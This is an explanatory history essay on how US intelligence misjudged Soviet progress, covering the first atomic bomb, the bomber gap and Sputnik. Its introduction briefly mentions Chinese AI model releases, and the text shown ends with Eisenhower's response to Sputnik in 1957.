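# Misjudging closed rivals' technological progress, from Sputnik to DeepSeek

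## Estimating a rival that hides its work

Since the 1940s, the United States has often misjudged the weapons and technology of states that conceal them. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely build its first atomic bomb in 1953, but it exploded one in 1949. Over the next decade, the same agencies credited the Soviet Union with far more long-range bombers and missiles than it built. The problem returned in 2025 and 2026, when Chinese companies released artificial intelligence (AI) models sooner than many Americans had expected.

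A closed rival is a competing state that withholds the information outsiders need to judge its capabilities. The Soviet Union of the early Cold War is the standard example. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official CIA history, describes a country where soldiers were everywhere but foreigners saw almost nothing of the bases, deployed weapons and arms factories. The exceptions were government-controlled events, such as the annual May Day parade, which often misled foreigners as much as they informed them.

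### What goes into an estimate

Intelligence agencies turn scraps of evidence about a secretive country into a written judgement called an estimate. In the United States, the most authoritative kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the agencies' agreed view and records any agency's dissent.

In June 1961 the CIA (1961) issued an estimate of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a warhead between the Soviet Union and the United States. Its contents page gives a fair idea of how analysts do this work. They started with the test range, where they could count new launch facilities and recent firings. They then looked at evidence of production, followed by evidence of deployment, including regions that would suit launch sites, suspected sites, and the number of launchers at each. Next they inferred Soviet decisions from public statements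 and from what Soviet strategy seemed to require. They estimated the size of the force last, for that summer and for several years ahead.

Outsiders can track a missile's test flights, but production happens indoors, so analysts guess at a factory's capacity from its size, its supplies and the output of similar plants at home. The intentions of a rival's leaders are even harder to determine. American intelligence agencies conceded in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–61* (1961) that they had no direct access to the highest Soviet decision-making bodies and might never get it. Five years earlier, in an estimate of Soviet forces that the CIA history reprints, they had explained that current evidence could not support a forecast three years ahead, so they had added their own judgement of how Soviet leaders might see their future needs. The resulting figures described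 forces that the Soviet Union "could acquire" and probably would, but the agencies declined to say with confidence that it would have them.

In a briefing note dictated on 14 February 1961, Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Board of National Estimates, distinguished between development (making a weapon work), production (making it in number) and deployment (putting it into use). The note was for the agency's director to use with Congress. The draft went unpublished, and Kent's colleague Howard Stoertz found it in 1968 while compiling the papers now in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

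Kent was confident about the evidence on the missile's development. The agencies had monitored Soviet test firings and photographed the launch area, and he believed they had detected virtually every successful launch. From this they could work out the missile's range, propulsion, guidance and likely nosecone, and estimate its accuracy and reliability within tolerable limits. Outside scientists and engineers had checked the results. Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and would have preferred to give no numbers. He gave them because the United States had no way to counter the ICBM and military planners could not wait. The numbers turned out to be far too high.

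The estimates of the missile's range and of the number of missiles appeared in the same document under the same official name. A reader who learned that the agencies had the range about right had no particular reason to suspect that their count was close to guesswork.

### Two errors and what they cost

An overestimate is a judgement of a rival's capability that later evidence shows was too high, and an underestimate is one that proves too low. Predicting that a rival will get a weapon later than it does is an underestimate. Both terms describe only the result, since an analyst may have reasoned well from poor evidence.

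Two habits of reasoning produce many of these errors. Mirror-imaging is assuming that a rival will choose what one's own side would choose in its place. Worst-case estimating means asking how strong the rival could be if the open questions went its way, instead of how strong it probably is. R. Gordon Arneson described the second habit in a State Department note accompanying a July 1949 atomic estimate. He wrote that military planners used these papers and that they "place a premium on being safe", so they assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

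Planning this way can be rational. Suppose that underestimating a rival's arsenal by one missile does four times as much harm as overestimating it by one. The forecast with the lowest expected harm is then above the middle of the range, at the number that the true figure has only a one-in-five chance of exceeding. More generally, if each unit of underestimate does harm *u* and each unit of overestimate does harm *o*, the planner should pick the number that has a probability of *u*/(*u* + *o*) of being at least as high as the truth. Such a figure does no damage as long as its readers, including legislators, know how it was chosen and don't mistake it for the agencies' best guess.

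People in different jobs also put different values on *u* and *o*. An analyst's underestimate may come to light in a single day, in front of a congressional committee, while an overestimate tends to be quietly revised over several years. Kent himself had to account for an underestimate in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), after his board failed to foresee the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

An armed service that requests money to meet a threat benefits when the threat appears larger. Stoertz recalled in the CIA papers that the Air Force member often dissented from the ICBM estimates on the high side and the Army member on the low side. This pattern is consistent with institutional interest but doesn't prove it, since officers' own line of work may shape what they sincerely believe about a rival. An underestimate leaves the public exposed to surprise, while an overestimate costs it taxes and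 may lead the rival to arm in response. The public also had the least chance of spotting either error, because the estimates were secret and reached it as fragments in political argument.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In 1942 American scientists overestimated Germany's progress towards a nuclear bomb, believing that Germany was between six months and two years ahead of them. Fear of a German bomb had helped to start the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how an intelligence mission code-named Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe and in 1944 found papers showing that the German work was far behind.

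The United States made the opposite error with the Soviet Union, and some of the same people made the estimates. They worked in the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the CIA when Congress created the agency in 1947. The dates below come from the documents Steury collected in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) and from the surviving papers of July 1948 and July 1949.

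| Date of the judgement | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | Not stated |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | Not stated, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Over three years of analysis, the forecast had become more precise but less accurate.

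Kent's ranking of the evidence does not apply to the atomic bomb. Test flights reveal a missile programme for years before the weapon is deployed, but an atomic bomb can stay hidden until it explodes. ORE therefore had to guess at the bomb's development, and its analysts based their guesses on their own country's history. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a 1948 memorandum to President Truman, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter acknowledged that the estimate still relied on American, British and Canadian experience to project from the available information.

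Steury holds that the American experience gave no valid timetable for the Soviet one, but the dates point to a narrower fault. In June 1947 the analysts supposed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, the stage the United States had reached in December 1942, and that "in the worst case" they would now move at the American pace. The Americans had taken about 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test in July 1945, so the same pace would have produced a Soviet bomb in January 1950. In fact the first Soviet reactor had started up on 25 December 1946, and the bomb followed 32 months later, very nearly the American pace. Starting the count five months late was a small mistake compared with treating the American pace as the extreme case and settling on a most probable date three and a half years after January 1950.

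Western analysts misjudged Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb mainly because they underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the known high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, some of it more than half uranium, and the Soviets often had to use ore that was only 1 or 2 percent uranium. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates took its figures for Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys. By 1946, however, the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

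Indirect evidence did reach the analysts. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is used to extract uranium metal from ore, and this amount could have yielded 60 tons of metal a month. Shipping papers later showed that some of it went to a known uranium works near Moscow. In their June 1947 report, the analysts correctly inferred that the Soviets seemed to be building two reactors to make plutonium, the explosive material for a bomb. But they set this inference aside because a project of that size would need more uranium than they believed the country had. A year later they raised their estimate of the reserves. They also raised the number of bombs they expected by 1955, to at most 20 or 50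 depending on when the first one came, but did not change their estimated date for the first bomb.

Better collection did not help either, because it covered the wrong material. Arneson called the July 1949 estimate the first in which reliable intelligence backed what had been educated guesses. The new intelligence concerned heavy water, one of two substances that can control the reaction in a plutonium-producing reactor. The other is pure graphite. Arneson wrote that there were not "even low grade rumors" of Soviet graphite, though he would not rule it out. The Soviets had chosen graphite for their plutonium, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

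Espionage also shortened the Soviet effort. Physicists inside the Manhattan Project, including Klaus Fuchs, had passed its secrets to Moscow, but as late as July 1950 ORE believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from this. Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. By that estimate, they would have produced a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spies, so espionage accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the gap between August 1949 and mid-1953.

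The analysts also misjudged how badly Stalin wanted the weapon. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a US Air Force Academy report drawn from Russian publications, records that the project became the country's first priority after Hiroshima. The CIA had seen a sign of this by 1948, when Hillenkoetter told Truman that the "highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. He presented this as evidence of slow progress, but it also showed that the project had Stalin's attention.

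Soviet security was severe. The interior ministry ran the weapons sites, and by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. But Houghton thinks historians have relied too heavily on secrecy to explain the failure. He points to the break-up of the wartime atomic intelligence team after 1945 and to a widespread belief that Soviet science was backward. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry would need 20 years to build a bomb.

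Some of the contrary evidence was in the Library of Congress, where Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the Air Force, later went through Soviet physics journals. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, they found that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 had been as advanced as any in the world. ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 but devoted none of them to the Soviet bomb; Berlin and the Italian elections seemed more pressing.

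Inattention and low regard for Soviet science explain the misjudgment of the Soviet atomic bomb more than secrecy does. Secrecy would justify a wide range of possible dates, but not placing the most probable one at the late end or keeping it there after Bitterfeld. A month after the Soviet test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, wrote of an "almost total failure" and blamed estimates based entirely on geological reasoning about uranium.

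### Detection and response

A physical measurement corrected the error. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, assigned the air force to detect foreign atomic explosions, and an interim network was running by the spring of 1949. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on special filters. The dust triggered the network's 112th alert, after 111 that had been caused by natural events.

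On 9 September Hillenkoetter gave Truman a cautious account, the *Report of Surveilance*, which listed four possible causes. The first was an atomic explosion in Asia, and the others included a volcano and gases from an American plutonium plant. British aircraft then collected more samples, and the US Navy found fission products in rainwater in Alaska and Washington. Laboratory analysis pointed to a plutonium bomb, and weather records pointed to the last days of August. A panel of scientists that included Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer endorsed the finding in a letter of 20 September. On the same day, according to Burr, ORE issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

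Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The news probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who had not known that the United States could detect a test and had wanted secrecy to avoid spurring the American programme. They responded by falsely claiming to have had the bomb since 1947. The New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* reported that officials in Washington doubted the claim at once.

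In Congress, Hillenkoetter argued that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months", counting from mid-1950, the earliest date. The committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, read the mid-1953 date into the record, and another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". A week later, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) again compared the test with the mid-1950 date alone. The government dissolved ORE late in 1950, and critics listed the missed bomb first among their specific complaints.

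The policy response was much larger. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The same day he directed the secretaries of state and defense to re-examine American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, dated 7 April 1950, opens with that directive and calls for a vast military build-up. It describes the Soviet threat as "more immediate than had previously been estimated" and warns that within four or five years the Soviet Union could deliver a heavy surprise atomic attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* quotes Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, as saying that *NSC 68* was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government.

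By then some estimates already overstated Soviet capability. In October 1949, weeks after the test, Air Force intelligence credited the Soviets with the ability to bomb the north-western United States and return home. Burr finds that this had little to do with reality. The Soviet Union had developed a bomb but could not yet produce many. At the end of 1951 it had only a handful that it could deliver, and it did not begin making them in quantity until 1953, the year ORE had expected the first.

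## The bomber gap, 1954–1958

The bomber gap was the belief, common in Washington in the mid-1950s, that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in heavy bombers, which could carry nuclear weapons from one country to the other and return. The Soviet Union already had many medium bombers, but according to the official CIA history, they could reach North America only on one-way missions. American analysts expected a heavy jet bomber to follow. They assumed that Soviet designers would take roughly the same steps as American ones, from a copy of the wartime B-29 to something like the B-52, the newest American jet bomber.

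The first example of the Soviet bomber that Western analysts called Type 37, and later the Bison, flew over Moscow's May Day parade in 1954. According to *May Day Parade*, a CIA briefing note written that week, the agency's estimators saw no reason to change their forecasts because of one aircraft. National Intelligence Estimate 11-5-54, issued that year, projected that the Soviet Union would have about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959, which was close to the actual number.

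### From ten aircraft to 247

In April 1955 Western observers watched rehearsals for the next May Day parade and saw as many as ten Bisons flying in formation. The National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), notes for a National Security Council briefing on 27 April, records the Air Force's response. Analysts reasoned that if ten could fly at once, at least 17 must exist, since some aircraft in any fleet are out of service. That meant series production must have begun in August 1954, about a year earlier than they had thought. From that date they projected 55 Bisons by the end of 1955, with output peaking at 13 a month by the end of 1957, for a total of 247. They had previously forecast 50 in service by the middle of 1957.

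The ten aircraft were the only observation in this chain. The step from 10 to 17 was modest and soon gained support. The CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955) reported on 5 May that photographs of the rehearsals had established that at least 13 existed. The growth in output was the weak step. Seventeen aircraft in nine months is about two a month, whereas a total of 247 required an average of eight a month throughout 1956 and 1957. The flights over Moscow could not show whether the factory would speed up that much. The briefers of 5 May used the B-52 programme "as a yardstick" and concluded that the Soviet one was running "a good bit ahead of ours".

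The rehearsals also revealed a second heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear, which puzzled the analysts. With the Bison already in production, they thought the Soviets more urgently needed a tanker to refuel it in flight. This was mirror-imaging, because it assumed that Soviet leaders valued the Bison as highly as Americans would have. According to the CIA history, Soviet leaders apparently never found the Bison satisfactory, and the Bear became the mainstay of their heavy bomber force. The Bear's appearance may therefore have been a sign that the Bison would never be built in large numbers.

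### The Aviation Day flypast

Popular accounts trace the bomber gap to a trick at the Aviation Day show at Moscow's Tushino airfield on 3 July 1955. In the usual story, a few bombers flew past the reviewing stand, circled out of sight and flew past again, so foreigners counted them more than once. The accounts disagree on the numbers. In the CIA history, observers took ten Bisons for at least 20, which implied up to 40 in service. *The M-4 Bison*, on MiGFlug's commercial aviation site, gives a count of 28. In *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), Michael Krepon writes that ten Bears and Bisons flew past six times and observers counted 60.

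The best evidence is a count in the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1955) of 4 July, the day after the display, which listed 12 Bisons, 7 Bears and 54 Badgers (medium jet bombers). It added that there were no more of the new types than observers had seen in rehearsals. Photographs had already established the existence of 13 Bisons, so the Soviets could display 12 without flying any past twice. If Soviet pilots did circle round, they do not seem to have fooled the CIA.

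The dates are also evidence against the story. Air Force analysts had arrived at a figure of 247 Bisons in April, ten weeks before the show, and *Communist Parades as an Intelligence Target* (David, 2018) traces the controversy to those April figures. They were based on a sighting of ten aircraft together in formation, which a smaller number of planes circling past repeatedly could not have produced.

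Soviet officials wanted to impress other countries with their aircraft. The CIA's *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans* (1955), a June briefing, described a surprising new Soviet effort to win international publicity for aircraft design. Soviet engineers visiting a trade fair in Toronto had called an American air display "obsolete" and suggested that the world watch Moscow for "something new". But showing off real aircraft does not mean that officials faked how many they had.

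American intelligence agencies themselves considered the possibility of a hoax in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957). They were sure the Soviets had at least 22 Bison and 12 Bear bombers, because competent observers had seen that many in the air together on 26 April 1956. They thought it unlikely that deception had inflated their count of current aircraft, because the Soviets had neglected easy ways to raise it and had let through evidence that lowered it.

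The agencies found it harder to dismiss the possibility that the Soviets were keeping a small programme going to suggest a large future force. Their only counter-argument was a general one, that the Soviet Union needed an intercontinental force, would have to rely on bombers for some years, and so would build them. The forecast of a large force rested on the same argument. The agencies admitted that they could not rule out "self-deception, to which the USSR may have deliberately contributed". The evidence for deliberate deception is thin, and the Americans themselves extrapolated from a dozen aircraft to hundreds.

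### The forecasts for 1959 and 1960

By March 1956 the agencies as a whole had adopted a high forecast. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (NIE 11-56, 1956) estimated that about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears were in service that January. It forecast 400 and 300 by mid-1959, out of a total production of about 700 and 460. The agencies wrote that they lacked the intelligence needed to estimate the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us", and admitted relying partly on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements".

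The agencies reasoned that Soviet leaders would think it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces. They judged that guided missiles could not do most of that work before 1960, so they expected the Soviet Union to make a substantial effort to build long-range bombers. This assumed that Soviet leaders would not be willing to remain weak for a few years and wait for missiles, but they largely were. The agencies had listed an early concentration on missiles among the developments that might force them to revise their figures, but after the surprise of 1949 they had good reason not to count on Soviet restraint.

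The forecast rose again in January 1957, when the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957) predicted 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. This forecast is the source of the popular claim that the CIA expected 800 Bisons. In 1956, the agreed text had included a warning that the agencies could not be confident of such figures. In the 1957 estimate, the warning was moved to a footnote, which the intelligence chiefs of the State Department, Army, Navy and Joint Staff supported but the Air Force's intelligence chief did not.

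The Army's intelligence chief also rejected the numbers. He pointed out that the Soviets had been making two or three Bisons a month for some time and would need to average more than ten to reach 500. He proposed a range of 180 to 500. The lower figure, which assumed that output would continue at its existing rate, was still nearly twice the number the Soviets eventually built.

The table compares the main forecasts with the later evidence. The figures for NIE 11-5-54 and for the aircraft built come from the CIA history. Those for the last two estimates come from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a comparison the president's son prepared for the White House. They include tankers as well as bombers.

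| Estimate | Date | Heavy bombers expected in 1959 | Heavy bombers expected in 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 | 1954 | About 100 (jets only) | Not stated |
| NIE 11-56 | March 1956 | 700 (400 Bisons, 300 Bears) | Not stated |
| SNIE 11-6-57 | January 1957 | Not stated | 800 (500 Bisons, 300 Bears) |
| NIE 11-4-57 | November 1957 | 250–450 | 400–600 |
| NIE 11-4-58 | December 1958 | 100–150 | 100–200 |
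| Later evidence | – | Fewer than 100 Bisons built, about 100 Bears in service | Fewer than 100 Bisons built, about 100 Bears in service |

Analysts corrected the forecast mainly because the bombers they expected did not appear. On 16 May 1957, Kent's Board of National Estimates reviewed the evidence in the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), which put 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in Soviet units. The agencies had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. The new count was also no higher than their count for January 1956, so the force had apparently not grown in 16 months. The CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) recorded ten Bisons in the Moscow display, as many as had rehearsed together two years earlier.

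The board agreed that these figures cast doubt on the forecast of 800, but it did not recommend correcting it immediately. It expected better evidence on production within a few months, and it doubted that it was wise to revise one "critical and contentious" part of a military forecast apart from the rest. The revision came in November, in the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957). Even then the armed services disagreed. The Air Force wanted the figures to cover only bombers, with any tankers counted in addition. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures were too high, and the Navy preferred the bottom of the range. A year later the agencies decided that the Soviets had probably given up any plan for a rapid build-up of the existing models, and their forecast for 1959 returned to about what it had been in 1954.

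### The Symington hearings

The public argument began soon after the first sightings. Papers Past's *New Russian Planes*, a New Zealand press report from May 1955, relayed *Aviation Week* magazine's claims that Soviet progress had shocked American military officials. The magazine blamed poor intelligence and civilian leaders who had misread it.

In 1956 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings on air power. According to Arms Control Wonk, the hearings concluded that the Soviet Union already had more B-52-class bombers than the United States and would gain strategic superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force received more money. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that from 1958 the Soviets would be "stronger than we are" and might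 therefore feel they should attack.

This testimony came from the service that would receive the extra bombers. The Press' *Comparisons of Air Power* (1955) reported that General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, had told senators that the first B-52s cost nearly $10 million each. At that price, another hundred would cost about a billion dollars. Institutional interest may explain why the Air Force resisted lower figures for longer than other agencies did, but it cannot explain the whole error, because those agencies had joined it in the forecasts of 1956 and 1957.

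### The U-2 photographs

President Eisenhower soon had evidence that the senators did not. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that the CIA flew with civilian pilots, first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. The C&E Museum's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, a reprint of a CIA account, reports eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain between 20 June and 10 July, five of them over the Soviet Union. The July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons, although the Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100.

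Because of these U-2 pictures, the White House refused Air Force requests for additional B-52s to "catch up". Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, later called the pictures "million-dollar" photography. But NIE 11-56 had put the number of home bases for long-range bombers at about 25, so the U-2 had covered only about a third of them. The pictures also could not show how many bombers Soviet factories would build over the next four years. These limits help explain why, six months after the flights, the intelligence agencies could still forecast 800 heavy bombers. The pictures were good evidence that the Soviets did not already have a large bomber force, but the forecast depended on assumptions about Soviet intentions.

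The public dispute continued because the evidence that could have settled it was secret. In November 1956 the CIA began giving Congress lower figures for Bison production, based on U-2 photographs, without revealing their source. Some members suspected that someone had inflated the earlier figures to win money for the Air Force, while others suspected that the White House had ordered lower ones to hold down spending. Both suspicions were reasonable for anyone who did not know about the U-2, and officials were not allowed to answer them with the evidence.

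The Soviet government knew about the flights before Congress did. Its July protest listed dates, times and cities, and the Cold War Museum notes that these details indicated Soviet radar could track the aircraft. The United States replied on 19 July that no "military" aircraft had flown over Soviet territory. This was literally true because the planes belonged to the CIA, but it made a public explanation harder. Secrecy still protected the quality of the photographs and spared both governments an open confrontation.

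The restrictions applied inside the CIA too. Its security office granted access according to job, kept the photographs in a guarded room and barred their use in the agency's publications. As a result, many analysts who worked on Soviet forces never saw them. The CIA's history of the flights, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), first circulated only among readers with security clearances. According to the National Security Archive, the agency published a heavily redacted version in 1998.

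## Sputnik, 1957

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Sputnik was a 184-pound aluminium ball, slightly larger than a basketball, with a radio that sent out a regular beep. The Soviets launched it as part of the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme in the earth sciences that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. US intelligence analysts had expected a satellite, and the White House knew that one was coming and did not much mind. Half the American public had never heard of satellites. Popular accounts nevertheless describe a surprise that threw the country into a panic.

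### Forecasts of a Soviet satellite

*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal, traces US forecasts of the first Soviet satellite. In a December 1955 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later, the CIA's scientific office moved the date up to late 1956 or early 1957, provided that Soviet leaders prized being first and spared no expense. In a March 1957 NIE, the agencies wrote that the Soviets could launch a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

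Much of the evidence was public. Soviet officials announced their satellite plans in the summer of 1955, shortly after the White House announced its own. In June 1957 a Soviet scientist told the Soviet press that the launch would come "in the next few months", and in July the CIA learned that another had mentioned September or October. Other remarks suggested a delay. In April 1956 Leonid Sedov, the programme's leading scientist, said that the satellites might not be ready in time for the Geophysical Year. CIA analysts could not tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to slow the Americans down. On 30 September 1957 the CIA reported that a Soviet scientist at a conference in Washington had said the satellite was still being tested; Sputnik was launched on the last day of that conference.

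The Soviets concealed the rocket, the launch site and the date. In 1956 analysts inferred from a Soviet delegate's joke about American radar that the satellite would launch from Kapustin Yar, the missile range they already knew about. Sputnik launched from Tyuratam, a newer range that the U-2 had photographed by May 1957. Analysts had seen signs of a coming launch since April, but could not tell whether the Soviets were preparing to launch a satellite or test an ICBM.

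The CIA's critics give it less credit. Houghton told Code and Dagger (*CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017) that agencies sometimes release such papers to cover themselves. The National Security Archive (2020) says American intelligence missed almost every important Soviet breakthrough of the time, including Sputnik and the first ICBM tests. This overstates the failure on Sputnik, because forecasts made before the launch got the year right, though partly by luck. Ryan and Keeley quote one internal review that found the March 1957 estimate rested more on "educated guesses than on hard facts", and another whose author admitted that the agencies had said only that the Soviets could launch a satellite, never that they would.

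The criticism is fairer for the ICBM. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful long-range missile test. When a congressional subcommittee asked about it three days later, the CIA's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny the claim.

### Why the United States did not launch first

Eisenhower's advisers had foreseen the political value of launching the first satellite. In May 1955 they drafted NSC 5520, a policy for a satellite programme. They wrote that "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" would go to the first nation in orbit, and that a Soviet success might weaken other countries' will to resist communism. Nelson Rockefeller, a presidential assistant, called the effort to reach orbit first a race "that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower still defended the programme after Sputnik's launch, according to the National Security Council's *Implications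 of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957).

The policy nevertheless put other aims ahead of speed. Work on the satellite was not allowed to delay military missiles. The satellite was also meant to test the principle of "Freedom of Space", under which a satellite could pass over any country without permission. The administration wanted that precedent for the reconnaissance satellites it hoped to build later.

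In the autumn of 1955 the Defense Department had to choose a rocket to launch a satellite. The Army offered one based on its existing Redstone missile. The Navy offered Vanguard, which promised better scientific instruments and had no direct link to a weapon, but two of its stages were still under development. The department chose Vanguard, partly because its advisers doubted that the Redstone had enough thrust. According to Ryan and Keeley, this choice delayed the American satellite by a full year.

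The Army meanwhile flew the Jupiter-C, a Redstone with extra upper stages, to test missile nose cones. By August 1957 the Army had proved three of the four stages needed for a satellite launch and had eight of these rockets to spare. A rocket of the same family launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

Some writers suspect that the administration was content to let the Soviets launch first. Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space* describes the Geophysical Year as convenient public cover for plans to build spy satellites, and historians still disagree about how much the wish for free overflight influenced the decisions of 1955. After the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the National Security Council (1957) that the Soviets had "proved very helpful", since Sputnik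 had crossed almost every country without a protest. But NSC 5520 had warned against a Soviet first, which would make little sense if the administration had wanted one. The documents are consistent with a government that was willing to come second but did not plan to.

Eisenhower had little enthusiasm for the American satellite project. By the time the National Security Council discussed it on 10 May 1957, the estimated cost had risen from at most $20 million to $110 million, and he complained that scientists were "gold-plating" the satellite before anyone had shown that it could orbit. Dulles warned at the same meeting that the Soviets would boast of their scientists' superiority if they succeeded and the United States did not try. The president kept the programme going but did not speed it up. He had a sound forecast of the Soviet satellite but underestimated the reaction to it.

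### What the launch proved

To send a warhead 10,000 kilometres, a rocket must release it at about 7.2 kilometres a second. Sputnik entered orbit at about 8 kilometres a second. A rocket that could put the 184-pound satellite into orbit could therefore send a much heavier object between continents.

The satellite's weight impressed American officials more than anything else about it. NSC 5520 had discussed a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds. At the Council meeting of 10 October, Eisenhower passed on a Soviet academician's remark that someone had misplaced a decimal point, but nobody else seemed to doubt the reported weight. Quarles conceded that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the administration had believed, although American officials had been about right on the launch date.

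Sputnik proved much less about weapons. Its orbit ranged from 215 to 939 kilometres above the earth, and that variation does a satellite no harm. But a warhead has to survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere and then land near its target. Eisenhower made this point to reporters on 9 October in *The President's News Conference* (1957). The Soviets had said their August missile landed in its target area, and he noted that "you can make target areas the size you please".

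One launch also could not show how many rockets Soviet factories were making or whether any were ready for war. In Goodpaster's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), a White House record of 29 October, Eisenhower remarked that it would be interesting to see how soon the Soviets got from a first test to "a true operational capability". In the terms Kent used in 1961, Sputnik was good evidence about development but almost none about production or deployment.

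### Public opinion

The Eisenhower Library repeats the usual story that Americans reacted to Sputnik "with a great deal of fear". Polls from the time only partly support it. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, reviewed them a year later at a seminar recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). He gave few exact dates, but all the results in the table come from after the launch except the Survey Research Center's figure.

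| Survey | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey Research Center, about April 1957 | American public | Half had never heard of an earth satellite |
| Sidney Hollander Associates | Baltimore residents | Asked how the Russians had done it, 54% did not know and 25% said that they tried harder |
| Gallup | Residents of Washington and Chicago | 50% saw a blow to American prestige; 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance |
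| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* | Minnesota residents | 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one |
| Opinion Research Corporation | Its own sample | 13% thought the country dangerously behind, 36% behind but able to catch up, and 46% at least level |

Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it "occurred in Washington and not among the general public". Officials had judged the public mood from newspapers, whose coverage varied. The *New York Times* ran a three-row headline about the launch, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* put a short article on page three.

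Several of these samples were local, and none of the questions were directly about fear. The results also show more than indifference, since 49 per cent of the Opinion Research sample thought their country was behind. The history magazine American Heritage reports that Gallup soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. Many people thus came to believe in a Soviet lead without panicking about it. Some of their calm came from overestimating American progress, as when Minnesotans expected an American satellite within 30 days, about three months too early.

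Sputnik may have changed opinion more abroad than in the United States. Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported a severe blow to American prestige and worry among allies about the military balance. The Globalist's *America and Sputnik* cites a Gallup poll showing that American prestige had fallen in six of seven foreign cities.

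### Eisenhower's reply

Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". In his *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts* (1957), he explained that the United States could have launched earlier by merging its satellite and military rocket programs, but that this would have harmed both science and missile development. He also denied that there had ever been a race.

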